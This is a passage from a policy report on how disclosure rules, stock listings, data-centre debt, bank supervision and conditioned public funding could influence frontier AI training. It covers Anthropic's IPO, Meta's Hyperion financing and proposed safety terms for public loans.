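SpaceX listed in June 2026, and in October it reported its first profit as a public company, driven by its AI business, as Parekh noted. That business includes xAI, but SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic, so investors can learn little from its profit about what xAI spends on training. Google and Meta present the same problem because their labs are part of much larger companies. Investors can see each company's total capital spending but have to guess how much of it supports frontier models.

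OpenAI is still private, and Parekh expects it to list in 2027. Parekh reports that it had submitted a confidential draft filing by June, which gives the public no figures. A company that raises money privately from institutions and wealthy people usually files only a short notice with the SEC, with details such as the amount raised and the names of executives. Investors can demand financial accounts as a condition of investing, and fraud law protects them, but the public has no right to see what they receive.

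Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI do not give regulators comparable information. Anthropic's supply contracts are now partly public, xAI's finances are mixed with those of a rocket company, and most figures for OpenAI come from its own announcements, the press and its business partners. A private laboratory can continue like OpenAI for as long as it finds enough private money, and Anthropic's $65 billion round in May shows how much is available.

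### A rule that made developers report training

Congress could require more disclosure. A useful law might make each developer report three figures a year: its spending on computing for research and training, the number of operations in its largest training run, and the total number of operations it used for research. The third figure would include the experiments that a count of single runs misses. The law would have to cover every developer that spends above a set amount, whether or not it is publicly listed. Otherwise OpenAI would be exempt, and other laboratories would have a reason to stay private.

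Developers could measure these figures fairly easily, because they already track what their chips do. The law would need to define how to count later training stages and failed runs, a problem the Treasury left unsolved in its outbound investment rule. Developers would object that rivals could work out how efficient a developer's methods were by comparing a model's abilities with its operation count. Reporting within broad bands, such as 10^25 to 10^26 operations, would reduce that risk, as would reporting confidentially to an agency, though investors would then not see the figures.

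Two earlier disclosure rules suggest how such a law might fare. In 2010 Congress ordered the SEC to make listed companies investigate whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mining. The SEC's 2012 rule also required some companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the declaration requirement in 2014 and again in 2015 because it forced companies to condemn their own products. The rest of the rule survived because the manufacturers' free-speech challenge covered only the declaration.

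A count of operations would be easier to defend than a moral label. If Congress made a developer describe its model as a threat to humanity, a court would probably see the same problem as in the minerals case. Even a count carries some legal risk, because the judges in 2015 also objected that the government had no good evidence that the declaration would reduce violence. A government that justified compute reporting as a way to prevent disasters might have to show how the reports would help.

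In March 2024 the SEC, without a specific instruction from Congress, adopted a climate rule that ordered listed companies to report material climate risks, and large ones to report some greenhouse gas emissions. States and businesses sued, and within a month the SEC suspended the rule until the courts decided. In March 2025, after a change of president, its commissioners voted to stop defending the rule. A compute rule that rested only on the SEC's general powers could be abandoned in the same way. A specific law is more durable, but the SEC can still weaken its enforcement. In 2017, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the most demanding part of the minerals report, which Congress had required.

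The evidence on the effects of the minerals reports is discouraging. In a 2016 paper, Yong Kim and Gerald Davis studied more than 1,300 companies' first reports. Nearly 80% of the companies could not determine where their minerals came from, and only 1% could confidently declare themselves conflict-free. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern Congo, and linked the rule to a spread of violence around small gold mines.

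A laboratory knows its own training runs far better than a phone maker knows the mines that supply its minerals, so compute reports should at least be accurate. But they might not slow training, because investors who saw that a rival had used three times as much computing would probably urge their own company to catch up. The reports would be more useful for informing other controls, for example by showing which developers a limit on research computing would affect.

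### Whether a stock market listing slows a developer

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, including SpaceX's $75 billion in June. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) showed that about 97% of the shares on offer were new, meaning the proceeds from them would go to the company rather than to existing owners. If that proportion held in the final sale, Anthropic received roughly $79 billion before fees, enough for about 1.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at $50 billion per gigawatt.

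The IPO raised only 25% more than Anthropic's private round in May, and its immediate effect on training is probably small because Anthropic already had more money than it could quickly turn into chips. The longer-term effect could be much larger, because a listed company can sell more shares later and funds that track a market index must buy its stock once the index includes it.

Buyers in the IPO could in theory claim back the whole $81.3 billion if a false statement in the registration statement made the shares worthless. This liability gives directors a reason to investigate safety problems and describe them accurately. It gives them less reason to avoid a dangerous training run, because a company that has clearly warned investors about a risk is largely protected against a claim that it misled them.

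Public shareholders may also press for growth. Nolan's report on the third quarter led with slowing growth, even though revenue had risen 47% in three months. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company that must balance profits against a public benefit. Early demand gives little sign of a large discount. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Anthropic charged $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and that trading opened at $111.50.

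The founders' votes and the trust's power over the board give Anthropic unusual freedom to disappoint those shareholders, at least for a while. Its contracts leave less freedom, because Anthropic would still owe payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft if a pause cut its revenue. It could afford a long pause only by spending its reserves or raising more money. On balance, the listing probably makes faster training easier, mainly because it adds a large source of funds while the new legal duties apply to what Anthropic tells investors, not what it trains.

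## Borrowing for data centres and the limits of bank supervision

Anthropic had to publish its main computing contracts before it could sell shares to the public. Companies that borrow to build data centres can often avoid that duty by selling the debt privately to large investors. Bank supervisors can restrict risky lending, but their task is to keep lenders solvent, so they may consider a loan for a dangerous training project sound if the borrower is likely to repay.

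### How Meta financed Hyperion

On 21 October 2025 Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build and own Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). Each side promised to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs, or about $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. The budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. It does not list AI chips, which make up much of the roughly $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity.

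Meta contributed land and unfinished construction to the venture, and Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture then made a one-time payment of about $3 billion to Meta, according to Fierce Network's *Investment firm to take 80% stake in Meta's Hyperion data center*, so Meta recovered some of what it had already spent on the site.

Most of the money is borrowed. In September, Bloomberg put the debt at $26 billion. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025) names PIMCO and "select other bond investors" as buyers in a private securities offering. PIMCO is a bond manager that invests on behalf of clients, not a bank.

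Meta's leases on the finished campus initially run for only four years, with options to extend, according to TelecomTV's *Meta Announces Joint Venture with Funds Managed by Blue Owl Capital*. Few investors would lend $26 billion against four years of rent, so Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions hold, it must make a cash payment, up to a cap, based on the campus's value at the time. For example, if the guarantee protected a value of $20 billion in the eighth year and the campus was worth only $13 billion, Meta would owe $7 billion, or less if the cap was lower.

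Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that Meta's guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders. The guarantee gave them a claim on one of the world's richest companies if the tenant left, while the deal's structure kept the debt off Meta's books.

American accounting rules generally require a company to include another entity's debt in its own accounts only if it controls that entity. A company controls a specially created entity if it has power over the activities that most affect the entity's results and is exposed to potentially significant gains or losses from it. Meta's 20% stake and its guarantee clearly expose it to losses, so the treatment probably depends on who has the power. Blue Owl's 80% stake supports Meta's position, but Meta's role as manager of both the construction and the finished property weakens it.

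The short leases also keep Meta's reported liabilities low. A tenant records a liability for the rent it is reasonably certain to pay, which may cover only the first term. At an assumed rent of $2 billion a year, four years of rent would add at most $8 billion to Meta's liabilities, less than a third of the venture's debt. A regulator who judged Meta's borrowing by its balance sheet alone would miss most of Hyperion's financing.

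### Where a government could attach a condition

Lenders can put almost any lawful condition into a loan contract, including limits on how the borrower uses a building. But the borrower at Hyperion is a landlord that trains no models, so a limit on training would also have to be in Meta's lease, and Meta would have to accept it. Lenders also have little reason to ask for one. If Meta broke the limit, the lenders' main remedies would be to end the lease or demand early repayment, and either could cost them the rent that services the debt. A government could require such clauses by law for new loans, but changing existing contracts would be much harder.

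Credit ratings influence who will buy a data centre's debt and at what interest rate. A rating agency could give a lower grade to a project whose tenant might face a shutdown order or huge damages after an AI accident. Regulators cannot require this, because federal law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Ratings would therefore reflect AI risk only once the agencies believed it threatened repayment.

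Insurers buy large amounts of long-term debt, and American state regulators set how much capital they must hold against it. For a life insurer, the basic requirement is about 0.8% of the value of a bond rated A and about 4.5% of the value of one rated BB. State regulators could raise the requirement for data-centre debt that depends on a single tenant, and insurers would then demand a higher interest rate or buy less. The regulators would have to justify the change by the risk of losses to insurers.

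A national bank may generally lend up to 15% of its capital to a single borrower, plus another 10% if easily sold securities back the extra amount. This limit is too loose to matter much for the largest banks. A bank with $200 billion of capital could lend $30 billion, more than Hyperion's entire debt. The limit has more effect when a bank lends to several projects with the same tenant, because supervisors can combine separate loans that depend on one source of repayment.

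### Who lends, and how much

The Bank of England published the broadest recent estimates on 26 November 2026. It expects the largest technology firms, known as hyperscalers, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about two-fifths of the capital investment that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned for the year, although the Bank may count other firms as hyperscalers too.

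Totals for each type of lender are harder to establish, partly because bonds change hands and banks also lend to the funds that buy AI debt. The figures below come from the Bank's estimate and the deals described earlier. They cannot be added together because the Bank's estimate covers a year's borrowing, while the others are amounts or ceilings for single deals.

| Lender | Late-2026 evidence | Main supervisor |
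|---|---|---|
| Buyers of hyperscaler bonds | More than $305 billion in 2026 | SEC for American funds, states for insurers |
| Private credit funds and their partners | Up to $34.5 billion for one set of Anthropic's chips | SEC for the fund managers |
| Suppliers | Up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes to Broadcom | None for this lending |
| Banks | No comparable total | Federal bank agencies |

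The SEC supervises fund managers mainly to protect their investors from deception and conflicts of interest. It does not examine each loan for safety as a bank supervisor would. Much of the identifiable AI debt is therefore outside the banking system, where governments have the most power over lending.

The Bank also estimates that hyperscalers' total commitments slightly exceed $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as the debt they have already issued. The total is what the companies might have to pay, and only part of it is money they have borrowed.

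### What supervisors may do about it

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve divide the supervision of American banks among them. All three can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice". The phrase had no binding regulatory definition until August 2026, when the OCC and FDIC adopted one in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026).

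The definition took effect on 2 November. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), it covers conduct that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and, if continued, is likely to materially harm a bank's finances or create a material risk of loss for the deposit insurance fund. It also covers some harm that has already happened. The OCC (2026) wants its examiners to prioritise material financial risks over policies, paperwork and other nonfinancial matters. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

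If a bank lent an amount equal to half its capital to data centres that all relied on rent from one unprofitable laboratory, supervisors could require it to reduce the concentration, hold more capital or insist on better collateral. But they would have no evident power to object if the same bank made a small, well-secured loan to a rich company that planned to train a model capable of helping terrorists build weapons, because that loan would be safe for the bank.

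Supporters of using bank supervision to limit AI training might argue that an AI disaster could bankrupt a data centre's tenant or damage the whole economy, including the bank. This argument has some force because lenders do bear losses when a borrower's technology fails. But the rule requires a likely harm to the bank or a material risk to the deposit fund, and most of the harm from a rare catastrophe would fall on other people. An agency would need evidence linking a particular loan to a financial loss, and experts disagree about how likely such a disaster is.

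Supervisors also cannot object because a controversial borrower makes the bank look bad. A rule that the OCC and FDIC issued in April 2026 stops them from criticising or punishing a bank over "reputation risk", meaning public disapproval that has no clear and direct link to the bank's financial or operational condition. Mondaq's *FDIC and OCC issue final rule prohibiting use of reputation risk* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 9 June. The agencies also removed references to reputation risk from joint documents that month, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk* (2026).

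A supervisor of lenders outside the banking system would have somewhat more room to act. A council led by the Treasury secretary can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The council could use this power on a very large private credit firm, but it would again be judging how the firm's failure would affect the financial system. The current Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also prefers loosening rules for banks to tightening them for their competitors.

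### Warnings without a lending limit

The Bank of England is concerned that AI debt could spread losses from one part of the financial system to another. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its Financial Policy Committee described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Broadcom's credit to its own customer Anthropic is an example of circular financing. Special-purpose companies like the one at Hyperion make the financing opaque because outsiders can't easily tell how much a hyperscaler would owe if AI revenue fell short of expectations.

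The committee also found that more capable agents and open-weight models had made cyberattacks and operational failures a more prominent threat to financial stability, and that recent incidents illustrated how hard it is to align and control agents. These risks connect frontier AI to a financial supervisor's mandate more directly than loan repayment does, but the obvious response within that mandate is to make banks harder to attack. A British restriction on lending would be a much larger step, and American investors could still finance a campus in Louisiana.

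The Bank announced lower capital requirements for British banks at about the same time as its warning about AI debt, and the change could let them lend another £175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026). The lower requirements are not specific to AI, but some of the extra lending could go to data centres.

### What happened when supervisors restricted leveraged loans

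In March 2013 three American bank supervisors, the OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve, tried to restrain leveraged lending by issuing joint guidance. Leveraged loans go to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. The agencies were worried by the market's rapid growth and by contracts that gave lenders little protection.

Under the Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance, regulators expected a borrower to be able to repay all its senior secured debt, or at least half its total debt, within five to seven years. In most industries, they also considered debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation a concern. White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* explains that a bank that made too many weak loans risked a lower examination rating even if it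 planned to sell them immediately.

*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) used the guidance to test whether supervisors can restrain a whole type of lending. It compared how large, closely supervised banks and other lenders responded to the original guidance and to the agencies' clarification in November 2014. The large banks cut back only after the clarification. Some of the lending then moved to nonbanks, such as investment funds, which supervisors did not control.

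The study also found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new leveraged loans. If so, some of the risk returned to the banks. Suppose banks planned to lend $10 billion for a data centre and supervisors made them cut this to $5 billion. Private funds might replace $4 billion of the shortfall and borrow half of that from the same banks. The developer would then borrow $9 billion, only 10% less than planned, while the banks' total exposure would fall from $10 billion to $7 billion.

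Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks lent on looser terms than banks. Funds that were as strict as banks would turn away some of the weakest projects, so lending standards could slow some data-centre construction. Strict standards would have little effect on Meta and other strong borrowers, because private investors already compete for their debt.

The comparison is imperfect because leveraged loans go to many companies, which lets a fund spread its risk, whereas much AI debt depends on a handful of tenants and suppliers. Private investors may reach their own limits on exposure to Meta or Anthropic sooner than they did with ordinary takeover loans. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscaler bonds already make up around 8% of this year's investment-grade issuance. But the move of lending to nonbanks that supervisors caused in 2014 has largely happened already in AI, where bond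 managers and private credit funds finance major projects from the start.

On 5 December 2025 the OCC and FDIC (2025) withdrew from the guidance. They said it was overly restrictive, had caused a significant drop in banks' share of leveraged lending, and had pushed loans "outside of the regulatory perimeter". Banks now define leveraged loans themselves and follow general principles, but examiners will still check their underwriting and loss reserves, according to the OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025). The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn at that point.

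Bessent saw the growth of private lending as a sign that supervisors had overburdened banks, Banking Dive reported. The agencies took the same view and chose to loosen the rules for banks. Martin Gruenberg, a former FDIC chair, pointed out that some private firms borrow heavily and have deep ties to banks, which is a reason to extend the rules to private lenders.

The guidance also had a legal weakness. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule, which the agencies should have sent to Congress before it took effect. They never sent it. Regulations from 2021 confirm that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and that examiners may not criticise a bank for "violating" it. The agencies also said they would limit their use of numerical thresholds in guidance. A binding cap on data-centre loans would therefore need a formal regulation, which takes longer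 to write and which Congress can overturn through a fast-track procedure.

### Refusing a laboratory for safety reasons

A bank might also decide on its own to turn away a developer it considered reckless. President Trump made that riskier with an executive order of 7 August 2025 against what he called "politicized or unlawful debanking". The order covers banks and other financial institutions that restrict services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs or "lawful business activities", according to DLA Piper's *“Fair banking” Executive Order targets politicized debanking and reputational risk* (2025).

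Training a frontier model is a lawful business activity, so a bank that announced it would not lend to any laboratory training models with more than 10^26 operations would give regulators an obvious case to investigate under the executive order on de-banking. The Texas Bankers Association's *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices* reports that the order told regulators to review banks' past and current policies and take remedial action, which could include fines. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the order also directed them to remove reputational risk from their guidance and examination manuals.

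Under the order, a bank can still refuse to lend to a laboratory for ordinary credit reasons, such as losses that are too large, chips that will lose value quickly or a lawsuit that could bankrupt it. A bank worried about safety could decline many loans for these reasons, but it would have to treat a dangerous laboratory with excellent finances like any other creditworthy customer.

A later president could revoke the order in a day, but the April 2026 rule on reputation risk would remain until the agencies went through the formal process of changing it. Neither change would give supervisors new power to judge AI training, so a president who wanted to use bank lending for that purpose would still need a different legal basis, most likely an act of Congress.

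### A financial limit that slows construction

Supervisors could slow the building of data centres without mentioning AI safety. They could require more capital for loans that depend on one tenant, or make developers repay the cost of chips before the chips become obsolete. They could also revive a version of the earnings test. If debt were limited to six times earnings, a project with Hyperion's $26 billion of debt would need to earn about $4.3 billion a year. Since an unfinished campus earns nothing, the test would have to rely on future rent, and a four-year lease would count for less than a twenty-year one.

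One advantage of this approach is that the agencies already have the power to limit unsafe concentrations, and the Bank of England's warnings provide financial reasons to consider doing so. A prudential rule could also win support from people who care about bank failures and have no view on AI.

Stricter rules would probably have a modest effect on the leading developers. If they raised the interest rate on Hyperion's debt by one percentage point, annual interest would rise by $260 million, about 1% of the campus's development budget, which Meta could easily pay. A young cloud company without a rich guarantor might lose its loan, and Meta or Google could then buy the chips it had planned to buy. The rules could therefore slow total construction a little while concentrating computing power in fewer companies.

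A limit on bank lending to data centres would also be a poor way to make AI safer. A data centre that serves advertisements and one that trains frontier models can have the same tenant and debt, so the limit would treat them alike. Supervisors would have to relax it once the industry's finances improved, even if its models had become more dangerous.

A government that adopted such a rule mainly to slow training would take a legal risk if it hid that purpose. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it appeared contrived. Banks could make the same argument against a lending limit if officials' messages showed that they were motivated by concerns about AI and had looked for a financial excuse afterwards. A limit based on evidence of likely losses would be safer in court, but it could be only as strict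 as that evidence justified.

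## Public loans, equity stakes and state funds with conditions attached

Bank supervisors can object to a loan only if it endangers the lender. A government that lends or grants money can set much broader conditions because it writes the contract. It could require a laboratory to pass safety tests and stop paying if the laboratory refused. Congress would have to authorise the spending, but it would not have to give any agency a new power to regulate AI.

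Conditions on public funding bind only developers that want the money. If a public loan saved a laboratory $500 million in interest but its safety terms caused delays costing $800 million, the laboratory would borrow elsewhere. The loan would mainly attract developers that already met the terms or had no other lender.

### Chip grants that restrict expansion in China

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to make semiconductors in the United States. Congress did not want recipients to also build up China's chip industry, so it attached conditions known as guardrails. The Commerce Department detailed them in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), published in the Federal Register.

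For ten years after an award, the recipient and its corporate group may not make a significant deal that materially expands their chipmaking capacity in China or another country of concern. An expansion is material if new floor space or production lines raise a plant's capacity by more than 5%. This definition originally mentioned only existing plants, so the department amended it to make clear that the ban also covers new ones.

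The restrictions are looser for older chips. A company may keep expanding existing plants that make "legacy" chips, such as processors of the 28-nanometre generation or older. It may also build new legacy plants if at least 85% of their output, by value, ends up in products used in the host country. A separate condition bars recipients from joint research or licensing agreements on sensitive technology with certain foreign entities, including most Chinese companies.

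A recipient must report a planned expansion even if it thinks an exception applies, and its chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the report. The department then has 90 days to make an initial finding. The company has 14 days to contest it, and the department has up to 60 more days to decide. A company that breaks the ban must repay the whole award, unless the department accepts a plan to reduce the security risk.

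The size of the grant limits that penalty. TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion is about 12% of what the company planned to spend on expansion in 2026. Interest on the repayment runs only from the final decision, so a violator would have had the money interest-free until then. The company will comply with the ban as long as expanding in China is worth less to it than the award and the government's goodwill.

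The department also attached terms to the grants that Congress had not written. It required companies that asked for more than $150 million to submit a plan for their workers' childcare. An agency with a broad enough funding law could add safety terms in much the same way.

A later administration can bargain away conditions set by contract. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's CHIPS grants into a 9.9% stake at $20.47 a share, Tom's Hardware reports. Intel announced that the government would also drop the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion it had already paid. A condition written into law is safer, since the government and the company cannot agree between themselves to remove it.

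### A nuclear loan and the dispute over a federal backstop

On 18 November 2025 the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to the power company Constellation to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor will produce about 835 megawatts, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for 20 years. If computing capacity costs $50 billion per gigawatt, that is enough electricity to run roughly $42 billion worth.

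The loan offers little influence over AI training because Constellation trains no models. A limit on training would have to bind Microsoft, which had signed its power contract more than a year before the loan. The reactor's electricity also mixes with other power on the regional grid, so nobody could trace it to a particular training run. Constellation had announced the restart along with Microsoft's contract, which suggests that it could have refused a loan with burdensome terms.

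A government guarantee for a laboratory's own debt would give the government more influence. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea on 5 November 2025, when she told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could lower the cost of financing chips. Critics took this as a request for a bailout. Friar wrote the same day that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout for AI, arguing that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place.

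OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said it had discussed guarantees with officials, but only for American chip factories. In October the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. A tax credit can carry conditions too, but a government cannot easily pause it once a company has met the published criteria.

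Anthropic's chip lease gives a rough idea of what a guarantee is worth. The largest guaranteed portion of the debt carries 5.75% interest and the unguaranteed portion carries 8.5%, a difference that would come to $825 million a year on $30 billion. That probably overstates the guarantee's value, because the unguaranteed lenders are also repaid last. Still, a developer that could save several hundred million dollars a year might accept quite demanding safety terms.

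Anthropic got its guarantee, apparently without any such conditions, from a supplier that wanted to sell chips. To attract the strongest laboratories, Washington would have to offer a better deal than Broadcom or Google. It would also struggle to punish a developer's breach by withdrawing a guarantee, because that would hurt the lenders who had relied on it. It could only refuse to guarantee new borrowing.

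### Chips for investment in the UAE deal

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed to trade access to chips for investment. The UAE would host a campus with five gigawatts of data-centre capacity, the largest outside the United States. According to press reports, it would receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

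In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Matching the full campus would cost about $250 billion at the usual price per gigawatt. The UAE also promised to align its security rules with American ones, mainly to keep the chips away from China.

Delivery was slower than the announcements suggested. The Commerce Department approved the first Nvidia sales in October 2025, after the UAE had made more specific investment plans. In November it allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of the yearly share reported in the press.

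In October 2025, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, which already owned shares in several AI laboratories, agreed with BlackRock, Nvidia, Microsoft and others to buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. The purchase might count towards the promise to "invest in" American data centres. But the money goes to the company's previous owners, so the purchase adds computing capacity only if the new owners build more than the previous ones would have.

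Washington gained leverage by approving chips in batches, since it could hold back the next licence until more investment arrived. Chips are also harder to replace than money. A laboratory that loses one investor can look for another, while the UAE had no comparable supplier outside the reach of American export controls. The UAE also had bargaining power, because American companies wanted its energy, capital and orders. Washington's leverage weakens as chips are installed, and the Commerce Department made its threat to refuse licences less credible in July 2026 by promising to look favourably on MGX's chip applications.

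None of the published terms limited what anyone could train. The arrangement used conditional access to speed up construction in both countries. A future government could use staged licences to demand safety tests at the campus, but it would have to give up some of the investment and sales it wanted from the deal.

### Norway's ethical exclusions

Norway's oil fund, worth about $2 trillion, owns slightly more than 1% of many large American technology companies. Its ethical guidelines exclude companies that make certain products, such as tobacco, or that contribute to serious abuses. An independent Council on Ethics investigates companies and recommends exclusions, and the central bank, which manages the fund, decides whether to exclude them. The fund then sells its shares in the excluded companies.

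On 4 November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the guidelines. The council had been examining companies with links to Israel's conduct in Gaza and the West Bank. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the existing rules could force the fund to sell companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which provide cloud services to the Israeli government. He argued that it would then no longer be a broad index fund and that Norwegians could see lower returns.

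The rules had lasted two decades, during which the fund excluded many companies that mattered less to its returns, but they gave way when they threatened some of its largest holdings. A state fund that adopted a rule against owning reckless AI developers would probably face the same pressure, since those developers or their parent companies would be among its best investments.

Selling shares would also do little to slow training. The fund buys most of its shares from other investors and has no contract with the companies, so it has no payments to stop. A sale might embarrass a company and lower its share price for a while, but it would not take cash from the company. A state fund has more influence when it buys new shares directly from a developer, because it can then refuse to pay until the developer accepts its terms.

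### The proposals for a public stake in OpenAI

The United States has no national wealth fund of this kind, but its government has begun to buy stakes in companies. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, count about 30 announced deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion. Most are in fields such as semiconductors, critical minerals and quantum computing.

Altman first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund, and Altman also spoke with Senator Bernie Sanders about the idea, Fortune (2026) reports. By July OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake for the government and hoped other laboratories would give similar stakes. The shares might go into investment accounts for American households. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI would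 be worth $42.5 billion.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The Intel purchase relied on money from the CHIPS Act, and no such law exists for AI laboratories. A lawsuit challenges even the Intel stake on the grounds that Congress had to approve it. Patterson and Mallaby note that a House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create a legal framework for federal equity investments.

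Observers disagree about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI presents the stake as a way to share the gains from AI. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked more like a "political move", at a time when the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its strongest models. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI's finances are weaker than they appear and that Altman wants to signal federal support before the company goes public, but Patterson thinks OpenAI has ample access to capital.

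If OpenAI gave the government the shares for free, the government would have no payment to withhold. It could influence training only through voting rights, a board seat or access to information, none of which appears in the published accounts of the talks.

Sanders wants far more government control. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. The tax would apply to those with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would manage the shares and vote them to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

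Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. A Democratic Congress might be more open to it, but many Democrats may not support a 50% stake, and Trump could veto it. Trump has said he is exploring ways to give the public a stake in leading AI companies, so a smaller version has a better chance.

### What a safety condition could require

A public loan to a laboratory could include terms like these:

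| Term | What the developer would do | How the lender would check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test its latest model for dangerous abilities before starting a larger run, and test the new model at agreed points during training | Outside evaluators choose some tests and run them on the model |
| Security | Protect model weights from theft to an agreed standard | Hired specialists try to break in |
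| Reporting | Report the operations used in each large run and in research as a whole | Auditors compare chip logs, cloud bills and electricity use |
| Pause | Stop a run after a failed evaluation until outside reviewers approve a remedy | The lender inspects the logs and withholds the next payment |

An evaluation before a training run has to rely on the previous model and on forecasts of what extra training will add, because the new model doesn't exist yet. Tests during the run would catch some surprises, but the contract would have to fix the passing score in advance, or the two sides would argue about it while training continued.

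The terms would also have to cover all the computing the developer uses, including rented chips and computing at affiliated companies. If they covered only the data centre the loan paid for, the developer could serve customers there and train its riskiest model somewhere else. The CHIPS rules address a similar problem by binding the recipient's whole corporate group.

Auditors checking the reports would have to account for nearly all of a developer's chips. A gigawatt of capacity holds about 900,000 H100 equivalents, and a developer that hid 5% of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 64 days. Annual reports would therefore be almost useless for catching a secret run. Auditors would need frequent logs from the cloud companies that own the chips, and those companies would have to sign the contract too.

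Some safeguards from other fields could help enforce conditions on public money. *Financing the AI Triad*, by Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), studied nine international funds, including vaccine and climate funds, to design a fund for AI in poorer countries. It recommends releasing money in stages after independent review, random forensic audits, protection for whistleblowers and rules against conflicts of interest. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that the design is untested for AI. A frontier laboratory would also have more money and more to hide than most recipients of development aid. Whistleblowers may be the most useful safeguard, because an employee would know about a secret training run that was missing from the logs.

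The lender would need to act faster than the Commerce Department does under the CHIPS rules. A contested case under those rules can take 164 days, while a laboratory with 25,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 116 days. The department can partly address this delay by suspending payments after its initial finding. A safety contract could stop payments automatically if a developer missed a test or refused an inspection.

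The government's leverage shrinks as it pays out a loan. If it lent $20 billion in eight equal instalments, it would still hold $15 billion after the second payment but only $2.5 billion after the seventh. A right to demand early repayment would preserve some pressure after most of the money had been paid, but officials would hesitate to use it because doing so could bankrupt the developer and lose the public's money. They could instead raise the interest rate after a violation, or save a large final payment for a developer that had followed the rules throughout.

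### When the state profits from the company it restrains

A government that owns shares in a company usually gains when the company grows quickly, which can lead it to promote the company. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that, after the US government bought shares in Intel, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel's shares had risen almost 400% by July 2026, though other chip companies had gained too. An official who promotes one company's products will find it hard to judge that company's safety impartially.

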